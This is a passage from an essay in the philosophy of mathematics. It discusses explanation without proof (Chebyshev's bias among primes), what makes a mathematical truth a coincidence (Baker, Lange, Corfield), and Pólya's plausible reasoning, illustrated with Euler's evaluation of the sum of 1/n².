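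This last claim seems too strong. Suppose that every proof of Hadwiger's conjecture had to start from the four-color theorem and build the cases with more colors on top of it. We would learn that the conjecture is true and that the pattern continues past four colors, but it would be odd to call the conjecture the reason for the four-color theorem. Mathematicians who expect the conjecture to explain the theorem probably also expect a different kind of proof. Lange requires only that a suitable proof exist, not that anyone has found it. So the example shows that mathematicians can identify a likely explanation before they have a proof, which is less than D'Alessandro needs.

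His other example is the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that for some problems we can check a proposed solution quickly but can't find one quickly. The set cover problem is to choose as few sets as possible from a collection while still including each of n items. Vašek Chvátal showed in 1979 that a known method never uses more than about ln n times as many sets as necessary, which is about seven times as many for a thousand items. Dana Moshkovitz later proved that if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee anything better. William Gasarch, whom D'Alessandro quotes, suggests that P ≠ NP would explain why nobody has improved on ln n. This explanation relies on Moshkovitz's proof to connect the conjecture to the limit, but the conjecture itself has not been proved.

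### Chebyshev's bias

Number theory has an explanation with a similar gap, and there is much more evidence for it. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that there seem to be more primes of the form 4k + 3 (3, 7, 11, 19, …) than of the form 4k + 1 (5, 13, 17, 29, …). Granville and Martin's *Prime Number Races* lists 619 4k + 3 primes and 609 4k + 1 primes up to 10,000, and 4,808 and 4,783 up to 100,000. The 4k + 1 primes first take the lead at 26,861, lose it at the next prime, 26,863, and don't lead again until 616,841. The ratio of the two counts tends to 1, and Littlewood proved in 1914 that the lead changes infinitely often. An explanation therefore has to account for why the 4k + 3 primes are usually ahead.

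The explanation is that the squares of primes are all on one side. The square of an odd number 2m + 1 is 4(m² + m) + 1, so the square of every odd prime has the form 4k + 1. Bernhard Riemann's work on counting primes suggests that the two forms don't balance if we count only primes. They balance if we also count the square of each prime as 1/2, its cube as 1/3, and so on. The squares all add to the 4k + 1 side, so that side needs fewer primes. There are 24 odd primes up to 100, so there are 24 squares of odd primes up to 10,000, and together they count as 12. The 4k + 3 primes should therefore be ahead by about 12 at 10,000, and they are ahead by 10. (There are too few cubes and higher powers to change this much.)

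The same reasoning predicts which other groups of primes should lead. Every odd square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8, so primes of the form 8k + 1 should trail those of the forms 8k + 3, 8k + 5 and 8k + 7. They trail each of the three at every point from 23 to a million.

This gives the typical size of the lead, but the actual lead varies around it. Granville and Martin give an approximate formula for large x:

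(lead of the 4k + 3 primes up to x) ÷ (√x/ln x) ≈ 1 + 2 × (the sum of sin(γ ln x)/γ over all γ).

The 1 comes from the squares. Each γ contributes a wave and is the height of a zero of the function L(s) = 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, where s is a complex number. The 4k + 1 primes take the lead only when the waves together bring the right-hand side below 0.

Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak worked out how often this happens in *Chebyshev's bias* (1994), using two assumptions:

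1. The generalized Riemann hypothesis. For this function, it means that all the zeros with real part between 0 and 1 have real part exactly 1/2. If it were false, the coefficients 1/γ would become functions of x, and some waves could grow until the 1 from the squares hardly mattered.
2. Linear independence. No γ is a sum of rational multiples of the others, so the waves don't line up unusually often.

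To measure how often the 4k + 3 primes lead, Rubinstein and Sarnak gave each number x a weight of 1/x. The plain share of numbers up to X at which these primes lead is unsuitable because, assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, it does not approach a limit as X grows, a result that *Sums of two squares are strongly biased towards quadratic residues* (2021) attributes to Kaczorowski. With the weights, the numbers from 1,000 to 10,000 count about as much as those from 10,000 to 100,000, which suits waves that repeat regularly in ln x. On this measure, called logarithmic density, the 4k + 3 primes lead about 99.59% of the time.

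Hayani (2025), in *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence*, obtains a version of the bias by assuming only the generalized Riemann hypothesis and counting each prime p as 1/√p instead of 1. Under that assumption, the 4k + 3 primes lead at almost every x, meaning that the share of exceptions up to X tends to 0 as X grows. (Arshay Sheth independently proved a more general result.) On average the lead grows like half of ln ln x, as does the contribution of the squares when primes are counted this way. This doesn't prove the figure of 99.59%, which concerns the ordinary count. But the squares have the same role in both arguments, which suggests that the explanation doesn't depend on one proof.

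If either of Rubinstein and Sarnak's assumptions is false, the figure of 99.59% may be false too, in which case there is no such fact to explain. The account therefore explains the figure only if both assumptions are true. Under those assumptions, it gives roughly the right size for the lead and correctly predicts which other groups of primes should fall behind.

### Could the proof be supplied?

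An explanation may lack a proof because nobody has found one yet, or because no proof could contain the explanation. If someone proved Rubinstein and Sarnak's two assumptions, the account of Chebyshev's bias would become a proof, and the squares would have the same role in it as before. A proof of P ≠ NP would complete Gasarch's explanation in the same way. In one earlier case, Euler argued by analogy for the value of an infinite sum, and mathematicians later made his argument rigorous.

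Even Lange's example, which is about a proof that fails, can be turned into a proof. If we put the finite proof next to the sine waves and note which step needs the number of functions to be finite, we get a proof that the rule holds for every finite sum but not for every infinite one. This proof contains everything in Lange's explanation. Weber and Verhoeven paired proofs with counterexamples for a similar purpose. So Lange is right that something can explain without being a proof, but his example doesn't show that an explanation can contain something no proof could.

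A real case of that kind would need a gap that nobody could ever fill. Suppose that linear independence were true but unprovable. On a dependence account, the squares could still be the reason why the 4k + 3 primes usually lead, even though the argument for the figure of 99.59% would remain incomplete. Granville and Martin thought it unlikely that anyone would prove either assumption soon, but that doesn't mean either is unprovable.

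## What makes a mathematical truth a coincidence?

The 4k + 3 primes seem to lead for a reason, whether or not anyone completes the proof. Other facts are easy to prove but seem to hold for no reason. For example, the thirteenth digits of π and e are both 9, as writing them out shows (3.141592653589… and 2.718281828459…). Mathematicians call such facts coincidences.

An ordinary coincidence might not have happened, but neither of these digits could have been different, so the word "coincidence" is puzzling here. In *Mathematical Accidents and the End of Explanation*, Baker (2009) discusses Michael Potter's argument that even a platonist, who believes that numbers exist independently of us, can't make sense of accidental truths about them. Potter equates being accidental with not being necessary, and says that not even God could have decided truths about numbers by throwing dice. Baker agrees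 that mathematical truths are necessary but doesn't think this rules out coincidences. If the universe is deterministic, everyday coincidences were bound to happen too, and we still call them coincidences.

### Separate causes and separate proofs

David Owens argued in a 1992 book that a coincidence is an event whose parts have independent causes. Suppose someone prays for rain and it rains the next day. An atheist will call this a coincidence, which for Owens means that the causes of the prayer were independent of the causes of the rain. Both events have causes, but nothing explains why one followed the other.

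Baker applies this idea to mathematics by replacing causes with proofs. The parts of a mathematical coincidence need separate proofs. His example is that 355/113 (3.1415929…) agrees with π (3.1415926…) to six decimal places. To prove this, he says, we must calculate π by some method and divide 355 by 113, and neither calculation uses any part of the other.

This example is less clear than it looks. Press (2009), in *Seemingly Remarkable Mathematical Coincidences Are Easy to Generate*, points out that 355/113 comes from the continued fraction of π, which begins

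π = 3 + 1/(7 + 1/(15 + 1/(1 + 1/(292 + …)))).

Cutting off the continued fraction of π just before the term 292 gives exactly 355/113. Stopping a continued fraction early always leaves an error smaller than 1 divided by the square of the denominator, which here is about 0.00008. The actual error is about 300 times smaller because 292 is so large. The general bound explains why some fraction with a fairly small denominator comes close to π. The coincidence is that such a large term appears so early, and nobody has found a pattern in the terms that would explain it.

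Nor do we need two separate calculations. The area under the curve

y = x⁸(1 − x)⁸(25 + 816x²)/(3164(1 + x²))

between x = 0 and x = 1 is exactly 355/113 − π. The curve never reaches a height of one millionth, so the area is less than a millionth, and this one argument proves that the two numbers nearly agree. But it gives no reason why they should. The numbers 25, 816 and 3164 are there to make the area come out as this particular difference, and other choices give similar formulas for other fractions.

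Baker has doubts about another of his examples, the sequence 1828, which appears twice in the first ten digits of e (2.718281828). He notes that calculating the second 1828 depends on the digits before it, so the two occurrences don't have separate proofs. We can get both from a single sum, 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + …, but the repetition still looks like a coincidence.

Owens's analysis faces the same problem outside mathematics. De Rizzo (2021), in *Explaining coincidences*, discusses a counterexample by the philosopher Tamar Lando. A hundred urns each contain balls numbered from 1 to 100. Flipping a switch draws a ball from the first urn and then another from the urn with that ball's number. Suppose the first ball is a 4 and the ball from the fourth urn is also a 4. The same flip of the switch caused both draws, but the match between their numbers is a coincidence.

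These cases suggest that a common source is not enough to rule out coincidence. Lange (2010) argues in *What Are Mathematical Coincidences?* that the parts of a coincidence may have a common explainer but no common explanation. Both appearances of 1828 in the decimal expansion of e come from the sum for e, but no known argument from that sum shows why they should match.

Close numerical agreement is not a reliable sign of a common explanation either. Press's program found that (12/ln 889)² + 1/e⁴ agrees with π to about 15 decimal places. The program generates around a hundred million random expressions at a time and looks for two with nearly equal values. Doubling the number of expressions roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so very close matches soon appear. The number of pairs explains why some expressions match this closely, but not why these two do.

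### Accidental generalizations

Coincidences usually have only a few parts, but a general statement can also be true by accident. Philosophers of science often compare the statement that every solid sphere of gold is less than a mile across with the same statement about uranium-235. The statement about gold is true only because nobody has put that much gold together. The one about uranium seems to be a law of nature, since that much uranium would explode long before anyone finished the sphere.

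Baker calls a true general statement in mathematics accidental if it has no unified, non-disjunctive proof. He counts a proof's separate cases, so a statement can be more or less accidental. He thinks ordinary coincidences also come in degrees. If someone prays for rain and it rains, both events depend on there having been water on the early Earth, but such a remote common cause doesn't stop the rain from being a coincidence. Similarly, every theorem follows from axioms, but that alone doesn't give its cases a common reason. Baker offers only a sufficient condition for being accidental, because a proof can fail to explain even if it doesn't divide into cases.

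Baker's first candidate is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The conjecture comes closest to failing for the smallest numbers. 4, 6 and 8 can each be written as a sum of two primes in only one way (2 + 2, 3 + 3 and 3 + 5), while larger even numbers tend to have more ways. It struck Baker as pure luck that the conjecture holds in these first few cases. By contrast, nobody thinks it is luck that every even number is a sum of two odd numbers, although 2 and 4 can each be written this way only once. Every even number is the sum of 1 and the odd number just below it, so the same reason covers every case.

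If Goldbach's conjecture is true, Baker considers three things that might happen:

1. There is no proof from the standard axioms. Then there is no unified proof either, so the conjecture is accidental.
2. Someone finds an elegant, unified proof, and it isn't accidental.
3. Someone finds a unified proof for all even numbers above some large N, but we have to check the rest one by one. Baker still counts the conjecture as accidental, because even the best proof is highly disjunctive.

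The first verdict assumes that only a proof can supply a reason. Baker notes that if the axioms could neither prove nor refute Goldbach's conjecture, it would be true, since any counterexample could be checked by calculation, which would refute the conjecture. But an estimate of how many ways we should expect to write a large even number as a sum of two primes might still give a reason why there is always at least one, just as the squares seem to explain why primes of the form 4k + 3 usually outnumber those of the form 4k + 1.

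The third verdict doesn't show which cases are accidental. A simpler statement with the same structure is that 2ⁿ + 2 > n² for every positive whole number n. When n is 4, 2ⁿ and n² are both 16. After that, each step doubles 2ⁿ but multiplies n² by at most 25/16, so 2ⁿ is larger from then on. We have to check 1, 2 and 3 separately, and for 3 the inequality is only 10 > 9. The statement seems to hold for a reason from 4 onwards and by luck at 3. If a proof of Goldbach's conjecture worked only above a trillion, we would have to check about half a trillion cases separately, so the conjecture would be extremely accidental by Baker's count, even though the proof would give a reason why it holds for all but finitely many even numbers.

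Baker's second candidate is the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough for any map if regions that share a border must have different colors. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some maps need five colors, and take one with as few regions as possible.
2. This map must contain at least one of 1,476 configurations, which are arrangements of neighboring regions.
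3. For each configuration, a computer checks that we can simplify the map there, color the smaller map with four colors, and use the result to color the original. So the original map didn't need five colors after all.

Philosophers have worried about the proof of the four-color theorem because it needs a computer and nobody can check it all by hand. Baker says mathematicians are dissatisfied mainly because it doesn't explain the theorem, which fits his definition, since the proof considers 1,476 cases separately. He concludes that our best current evidence suggests the theorem is accidental, though this could change if someone finds a unified proof.

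Later work has not produced one. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a proof with the same plan and only 633 configurations, but it also needs a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier verified the theorem with a proof assistant, which made it more certain but no easier to explain. By Baker's count, the 1997 proof is less than half as disjunctive as the first, but it would be strange to say it explains the theorem more than twice as well.

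The number of cases also doesn't reflect what kind of cases they are. In the proof of the four-color theorem, each configuration occurs in infinitely many maps, and the same strategy handles all 633 or 1,476 configurations, depending on the version of the proof. Each check of Goldbach's conjecture, by contrast, covers only one even number. Baker mentions that a better measure might depend on how specific the cases are and how natural the division into cases is, but he doesn't develop one.

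### The same numbers twice

On Lange's account, a mathematical truth is a coincidence when its parts have no unified explanation. He denies that a coincidence is just a surprising result, or that it has to be misleading. Two patterns that look equally odd at first illustrate the difference.

The first case is a pair of equations:

2x²(x² − 1) = 3(y² − 1) and x(x − 1)/2 = 2ⁿ − 1.

In whole numbers, both equations have the same positive solutions for x, namely 1, 2, 3, 6 and 91. The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *All positive solutions, x, for each of two Diophantine equations* quotes the mathematician Richard Guy, "True, but why the coincidence?"

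The second equation can be rewritten as (2x − 1)² = 2ⁿ⁺³ − 7, so its solutions correspond to the odd squares that are 7 less than a power of two, which are 1, 9, 25, 121 and 32,761. The first equation becomes (2x² − 1)² = 6y² − 5, which has no obvious connection to powers of two. Each equation can have its own proof that there are no other solutions, but as far as anyone seems to know, no single argument explains why the same values of x solve both.

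Two identical lists can have a common reason, though. *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs* (Lange 2016) quotes the mathematician Terry Gannon, who kept running into the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 while writing his thesis. For example, the cosine of a fraction of a full turn is rational exactly when the fraction's denominator, in lowest terms, is one of these numbers. The cosine of a third of a turn is −1/2, but the cosine of a fifth of a turn is irrational. The same numbers appear in a theorem about theta functions, which are a kind of infinite sum.

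The two theorems share this list because the five numbers are the only n for which at most two of the numbers from 1 to n have no factor in common with n (apart from 1). For 6 they are 1 and 5, while for 5 they are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Lange says that proofs of the two theorems explain the shared list if both rely on this property of the numbers and on nothing else about them. If one of the proofs used the property only to find the five numbers and then treated them one by one, it would not help explain the list. Nobody appears to have found a property like this for 1, 2, 3, 6 and 91.

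Lange's other case is the calculator result that D'Alessandro and Lehet used against schemas: 37 divides any number typed along a row of keys and back. The same is true of the columns and diagonals of the keys from 1 to 9, starting from either end, so there are sixteen such numbers, including 123321 and 951159. Dividing each one by 37 proves this, but the result still looks like an accident.

Since the three digits are evenly spaced, we can write them as a, a + d and a + 2d, where d may be negative. The six-digit number is then

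100,000a + 10,000(a + d) + 1,000(a + 2d) + 100(a + 2d) + 10(a + d) + a
= 111,111a + 12,210d
= 1221(91a + 10d),

and 1221 is 3 × 11 × 37. With a = 1 and d = 1, for example, this gives 1221 × 101 = 123,321. The same reason covers all sixteen numbers, so the result is not a coincidence. It also covers 135531, whose digits are evenly spaced but don't lie on a line of keys. In fact, a six-digit number that reads the same in both directions is divisible by 37 only if its first three digits are evenly spaced, so the proof has found what the result depends on.

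Lange (2025) uses this example in *Explanatory Proofs and Grounding in Mathematics* to defend his view that checking cases separately may explain nothing at all. Maarefi (2025) had argued that a proof which counts the sevens from 1 to 99,999 one by one is at least slightly explanatory, because it gives the facts that ground the total. Lange replies that this assumes what Maarefi needs to show, that proofs explain by giving grounds. He adds that mathematicians still asked whether the calculator result was a coincidence after they had a case-by-case proof. If that proof had been even slightly explanatory, he says, it would presumably have shown that the result was not entirely a coincidence.

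That last step doesn't quite follow, because people can ask for a better explanation when they already have a poor one. But Baker draws a distinction that accounts for both reactions. A case-by-case proof explains a general truth from the bottom up, by accounting for each of its parts, but not from the top down, by accounting for the whole. So Maarefi can be right that the sixteen divisions partly explain why each number is divisible by 37, even though they don't explain why the sixteen results agree.

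### When are two proofs one?

If a coincidence is a truth with no unified proof, we need a reason not to count any two proofs joined together as one. For example, we could prove that one equation has the solutions 1, 2, 3, 6 and 91, then prove the same for the other, and conclude that they have the same solutions. The OEIS entry gives a single formula that connects y with the power of two, but this only restates the coincidence. The formula comes from solving the first equation for x and substituting the result into the second, so it works only because the two equations share their solutions.

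De Rizzo tries to exclude such cases by looking at the link between an explanation and the fact it explains. A link is a general, law-like pattern. In the calculator case, the fact that 1221 divides every number of this form is a link that covers all sixteen numbers together. Another link is that a conjunction is true because each of its parts is true, but this is too general, since it applies to every conjunction. A link that named the sixteen numbers would be too specific. On De Rizzo's account, facts are coincidental if no explanation of them has a link that unifies them.

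He doubts that anyone can define this kind of unification, and gives only necessary conditions for it. One is that the objects in question must fall under a natural type mentioned in the link. This condition depends heavily on what "natural" means, and David Corfield's account of mathematical accidents is also based on that notion.

Corfield compares mathematical concepts with natural kinds, such as gold or water, and proposes that accidental truths are those that use unnatural concepts. He invents the word "cubeprime" for a number that is either prime or a perfect cube. If we write thirteen in any base and reverse its digits, the result is cubeprime. In base 10, for example, we get 31. For bases 2 to 13 in order, the results are 11, 13, 7, 17, 8, 43, 41, 37, 31, 23, 13 and 1, and in every larger base thirteen is a single digit, so reversing it changes nothing. All of these numbers are prime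 except 8 and 1, which are cubes, and the word seems to have been invented only to include those two.

Baker has some sympathy for this approach but doubts that natural kinds in mathematics are any clearer than accidents. He also objects that Goldbach's conjecture may be accidental even though "even number", "sum" and "prime" are natural concepts. He suggests explaining naturalness in terms of accidents instead, so that a concept is unnatural if it appears only in accidental truths.

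The calculator result raises a different problem for Corfield's proposal. "Number typed along a line of calculator keys and back" is about as artificial as "cubeprime", but the result is not an accident. The proof replaces the artificial description with a natural one, three evenly spaced digits. So it seems better to ask, as De Rizzo does, whether the reason is natural rather than whether the statement is. We still need a way to recognize natural reasons, but we don't have to reject a theorem because someone stated it oddly.

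Lange tests the difference between one proof and two on the formula 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. If n is even, we can pair the first number with the last, the second with the second to last, and so on. This gives n/2 pairs that each add up to n + 1. If n is odd, there are (n − 1)/2 pairs and the middle number, (n + 1)/2, is left over. The total is

(n − 1)(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1)/2 = n(n + 1)/2,

the same as before. Someone who reads this proof may well wonder whether it is a coincidence that the even and odd cases agree.

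The proof that writes the sum forwards and backwards doesn't need two cases. Lange argues that the second row shows what the cases have in common, since the numbers balance around (n + 1)/2 whether or not that midpoint is in the list, and so it is more than a trick for merging them. This seems right, and it also explains why the formula for 355/113 − π doesn't help. That formula combines two calculations into one without showing anything that the two numbers have in common.

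Lange allows that a result can lack a full explanation without being an utter coincidence. He would say this of a striking general result that had a proof by induction but no proof that treated every case alike, including the first.

### What coincidence is relative to

On both Baker's and Lange's accounts, whether a truth is a coincidence depends on which proofs exist, not on which ones people have found. For example, the number 196,884 appears as a coefficient in the j-function, which belongs to the theory of elliptic curves. John McKay noticed that it is also 1 + 196,883, the sum of the two smallest dimensions in which a huge algebraic object called the Monster group can act in an irreducible way. Many mathematicians at first thought this was a coincidence, because the two theories seemed almost completely unrelated. But the other coefficients turned out to be combinations of such dimensions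 too, and Richard Borcherds eventually connected the two theories. Baker concludes that the match was not a coincidence, and on his account the mathematicians who called it one were mistaken even before the connection was found.

Martin (2021), in *Indeterminacy, Coincidence, and "Sourcing Newness" in Mathematical Research*, focuses more on what people do with the word "coincidence". He suggests that calling two mathematical facts a coincidence roughly means that it isn't worth looking for a connection between them, and that "That's no coincidence!" means the opposite. This describes how the word guides research and explains why mathematicians use it without proving that no connection exists. But whether a search is worthwhile depends partly on what there is to find. McKay's match could have seemed not worth investigating and still have had a reason, so we need something like Lange's notion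 to say what the skeptics got wrong.

We can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a result has an explanation just because we have reason to expect one. Baras, in *How Can Necessary Facts Call for Explanation?*, points out that the calculator result makes us curious and gives us some reason to expect an explanation, while 5 × 8,965 = 44,825 does neither. Guy's two equations also give us some reason to expect an explanation, but nobody seems to have found one so far.

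Baker also considers defining accidents relative to a theory. Goodstein's theorem, a statement about whole numbers, can be proved in set theory but not from the usual axioms of arithmetic (first-order Peano arithmetic). Baker suggests that such a result might be accidental relative to arithmetic but explicable in set theory. He knows of no case in which a stronger theory makes an existing proof less disjunctive, though he sees no reason in principle why this couldn't happen. On this view, a result that is accidental in arithmetic may still have a reason, but one that needs concepts from outside arithmetic.

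Lange makes explanation relative to context as well. He discusses a number trick that starts with any two numbers, x and y. Each later number is the sum of the previous two, so the list continues x + y, x + 2y, 2x + 3y, 3x + 5y, 5x + 8y and so on. The first ten numbers always add up to 11 times the seventh. We can prove this by adding them up, which gives

55x + 88y = 11(5x + 8y).

This proof covers every choice of x and y at once, so it is no coincidence that the trick has worked each time. But it also highlights that the x-total is 11 times the x-part of the seventh number and the y-total is 11 times its y-part, and it calculates the two totals separately. Lange says that once people have noticed this, the proof no longer explains why the trick works, and they need one that treats x and y together.

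There is a proof like that. If we call the seventh number s and the eighth t, we can work outwards in both directions:

13s − 8t, 5t − 8s, 5s − 3t, 2t − 3s, 2s − t, t − s, s, t, s + t, s + 2t.

When we add these up, the t's cancel and the total is 11s. This holds for any list that follows the rule. The x-parts and the y-parts each form such a list, so the two agree for the same reason.

The first proof still explains why the trick works for every choice of starting numbers, and it never explained why the x-parts and y-parts agree, so it seems misleading to say that it stopped explaining. Lange argues that what strikes people is not just a matter of individual taste, because mathematicians in the same context generally agree about it. But we don't need their agreement to settle whether the match between 55 and 88 is a coincidence. Once the context determines which match people are asking about,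 whether that match has a common reason is a mathematical question.

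## What does Pólya's plausible reasoning add to proof?

Someone who notices a match like the one between Guy's two equations has to decide whether to look for a reason without knowing whether one exists. Gowers (2023) considers such judgments a fundamental part of research. Solving a problem takes so long that mathematicians have to guess which statements are likely to be true and which are likely to have easy proofs. George Pólya studied this kind of guessing in his two-volume *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954).

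In *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics*, Pólya (1954) contrasts demonstrative reasoning, which is proof, with plausible reasoning, which raises or lowers confidence in a claim without proving it. A proof is final and follows rules that logicians have codified, while plausible reasoning is provisional and people agree much less about its standards. Physicists, lawyers and historians rely on plausible reasoning, and so do mathematicians, who have to guess a theorem before they can prove it and guess the idea of a proof before they can work out the details.

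Plausible reasoning is also defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn its conclusion even if no step was a mistake. For example, Fermat conjectured that 2^(2^n) + 1 is always prime after checking the first five values, 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537. All five are prime, but the next value, 4,294,967,297, equals 641 × 6,700,417.

### Four patterns

Pólya's second volume sets out patterns of plausible inference. Four of them are:

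1. A implies B, and B turns out to be true. This makes A more credible.
2. A implies B, B was very improbable in itself, and B turns out to be true. This makes A much more credible.
3. A is analogous to B, and B becomes more credible. This makes A somewhat more credible.
4. A and B can't both be true, and B turns out to be false. This makes A more credible.

We can derive the effect of a verified consequence from the rules of probability. A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Let P(A) be someone's credence in A, and let P(A given B) be the credence they should have in A after learning B and nothing else. This is P(A and B)/P(B). If A implies B, then "A and B" is true exactly when A is true, so

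P(A given B) = P(A)/P(B).

Since P(B) is at most 1, learning B can't lower the credence in A, and the smaller P(B) was, the more the credence rises. A credence of 0.2 in A rises to 0.8 if P(B) was 0.25, but only to 0.25 if P(B) was 0.8.

One of Pólya's cases is Euler's formula V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid such as a cube. An icosahedron has 12 corners, 30 edges and 20 faces, and 12 − 30 + 20 = 2. The formula can be rewritten as E = (V − 1) + (F − 1). If we picked three numbers at random from 1 to 30, the third would be the sum of the first two about one time in 60, so the icosahedron's agreement with the formula looks like strong evidence for it. Corfield (2001), in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, thinks this exaggerates the strength of the evidence. The number of edges of a solid is always at least 1.5 times the number of corners and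 at least 1.5 times the number of faces, so anyone who knows this should find the agreement less surprising.

A consequence gives a conjecture no support if we were already certain of it. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau imagine trains that run every 15 minutes on Mondays. If the trains run that often every day, seeing them do so is no evidence that today is Monday. The formula gives the same answer, because P(B) is 1. This also happens with mathematical conjectures, although Wagenmakers and Gronau suggest that it may never. Goldbach's conjecture implies that there are infinitely many primes, since finitely many primes would have only finitely many sums of two. Euclid had already proved this, so it does not support the conjecture.

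Corfield raises another difficulty, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Every multiple of 4 is even. If we learn that an unknown number is either 2 or 6, we have verified that it is even, but we also know that it isn't a multiple of 4. The formula still holds, because it applies to someone who learns only B, that the number is even. But Pólya's pattern can mislead anyone who applies it to two statements and ignores what else they know.

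The collapse of a rival has a similar formula. If A and B can't both be true, then

P(A given not B) = P(A)/(1 − P(B)).

Suppose we put n points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, making sure that no three lines cross at the same place inside. For one to five points, the lines divide the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. The number may double each time, or it may be 1 + n(n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, which fits equally well. If our credences are 0.6 in doubling and 0.3 in the longer formula, learning that six points don't give 32 regions raises the second credence to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. (They give 31, as the longer formula predicts.)

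Analogy is harder to turn into a formula. On Corfield's reading, Pólya measures the strength of an analogy between A and B by our hope for a common ground from which both would follow. Let H be this common ground, with a credence of 0.2. Suppose that if H is false, A and B are independent and each has a credence of 0.25. Then P(A) and P(B) are both 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. Learning B raises the credence in H to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and the credence in A to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. In this model, B supports A only because both may follow from H.

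### Why Pólya avoided numbers

Pólya thought that reasonable people would agree on whether a discovery makes a conjecture more credible, but not on how much. The amount depends on background knowledge that a person may not be able to put into words.

Corfield gives a good example of this, though not to defend Pólya. After his first match between the j-function and the Monster group, McKay found that the next coefficient, 21,493,760, is 21,296,876 + 196,883 + 1, the sum of the group's three smallest dimensions. A few sums like this made mathematicians nearly certain that there was some connection. Corfield showed the sums to an audience of non-mathematicians, who were not convinced at all. They seemed disappointed that some of the sums use the same dimension more than once, which mathematicians know is normal when a group acts on a space. The mathematicians and the audience had different ideas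 of how easily such sums might come out right by chance.

Pólya also had a calculation that seemed to show that assigning numbers to plausibility leads to absurd results. Astronomers discovered Neptune where Newton's theory of gravitation, applied to irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, predicted it would be. The probability of a planet being within one degree of a given position by chance is about 1/13,100, or 1/180 if we assume that it lies in roughly the same plane as the other planets. Since Newton's theory implied the discovery, the theory's own probability could not have been higher than 1/180. But astronomers were already confident in the theory, so Pólya decided that it was safer to do without numbers.

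The physicist Edwin Jaynes, whose correction Corfield reports, found the mistake. The figure of 1/180 is not P(B). It is the probability of finding the planet there on a rival theory, which says only that there is another planet somewhere in that plane. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in Newton's theory and 0.1 in the rival should have

P(B) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/180 ≈ 0.9006,

and the discovery then raises the credence in Newton's theory to about 0.9994. According to Jaynes, Pólya accepted the correction. Pólya had other objections to using numbers, for example that different kinds of evidence are hard to compare, and Jaynes's correction doesn't affect these.

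### Euler's sum

The best-known example in Pólya's book is Euler's discovery of the value of

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

the sum of 1/n² over all positive whole numbers n. Jacob Bernoulli had tried to find it and failed. Euler's idea was to treat a function with infinitely many roots as if it were a polynomial.

If a polynomial has the value 1 at x = 0, its roots determine its coefficients. For example, the polynomial of degree 4 with the roots 2, −2, 3 and −3 is

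(1 − x²/4)(1 − x²/9) = 1 − (1/4 + 1/9)x² + x⁴/36,

so the coefficient of x² is minus the sum of 1/4 and 1/9. Euler applied the same rule to the sine:

1. The sine has the expansion sin x = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …, so sin x/x = 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − ….
2. Apart from 0, the sine is zero exactly at π, −π, 2π, −2π, 3π, −3π and so on. These are the roots of sin x/x.
3. If sin x/x behaves like a polynomial, it is the product of a factor 1 − x/r for each root r. Multiplying the factors for π and −π gives 1 − x²/π², and the other pairs work in the same way. So sin x/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)….
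4. In this product, the coefficient of x² is −(1/π² + 1/4π² + 1/9π² + …). In the expansion it is −1/6.
5. Setting these equal and multiplying by −π² gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6.

As Pólya says, the third step is a fallacy in strict logic, since it applies a rule for polynomials to something that isn't one. Euler knew the step was risky and looked for ways to test it.

Euler had already calculated the sum by another method, because adding a thousand terms directly still leaves an error of about 0.001. His value, 1.644934, agrees with π²/6. The coefficient of x⁴ gave him another prediction, that 1 + 1/16 + 1/81 + … = π⁴/90, and this also agreed with a numerical calculation.

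Euler then tried the method on 1 − sin x, which is zero at π/2, −3π/2, 5π/2, −7π/2 and so on. The graph touches the axis at these points without crossing it, so each root counts twice and its factor appears squared. The coefficient of x in the product is therefore

−(4/π)(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …).

In the expansion 1 − x + x³/6 − …, this coefficient is −1, so the sum in brackets has to be π/4. Leibniz had already found this value by a different method. Euler called the agreement "a great confirmation" of his method, but he kept checking and eventually found a different proof that the original sum is π²/6.

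The numerical checks verify consequences of the product for sin x/x. Leibniz's series supports the product by analogy, since it comes from the product for another function. All of these checks make it more likely that π²/6 is right, but none of them explains why. With only the decimals, Euler might have noticed that 1.644934 is close to π²/6. The match would have been good evidence, because π²/6 is a very simple expression, but it would not have explained why π appears.

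The comparison with polynomials suggests why π appears. The sine is zero at the multiples of π, and a polynomial's roots determine its coefficients. But this is the reason only if the rule applies to sin x/x, and it doesn't apply to every function. For example, eˣ is never zero and equals 1 at 0, so multiplying sin x/x by eˣ leaves its roots and its value at 0 unchanged. Euler's rule would therefore give the same product for both functions, even though they are different.

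So sin x/x must resemble a polynomial in some further way. Corfield mentions that it never becomes infinite and that it behaves the same way far to the right and far to the left. Mathematicians later found a general theorem about expressing functions as products over their roots, which Corfield describes as the common ground between polynomials and sin x/x. Replacing the analogy with that theorem turns Euler's argument into a proof without changing the reason it gives. His checks had made it more likely that such a theorem existed.

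### What checked cases are worth

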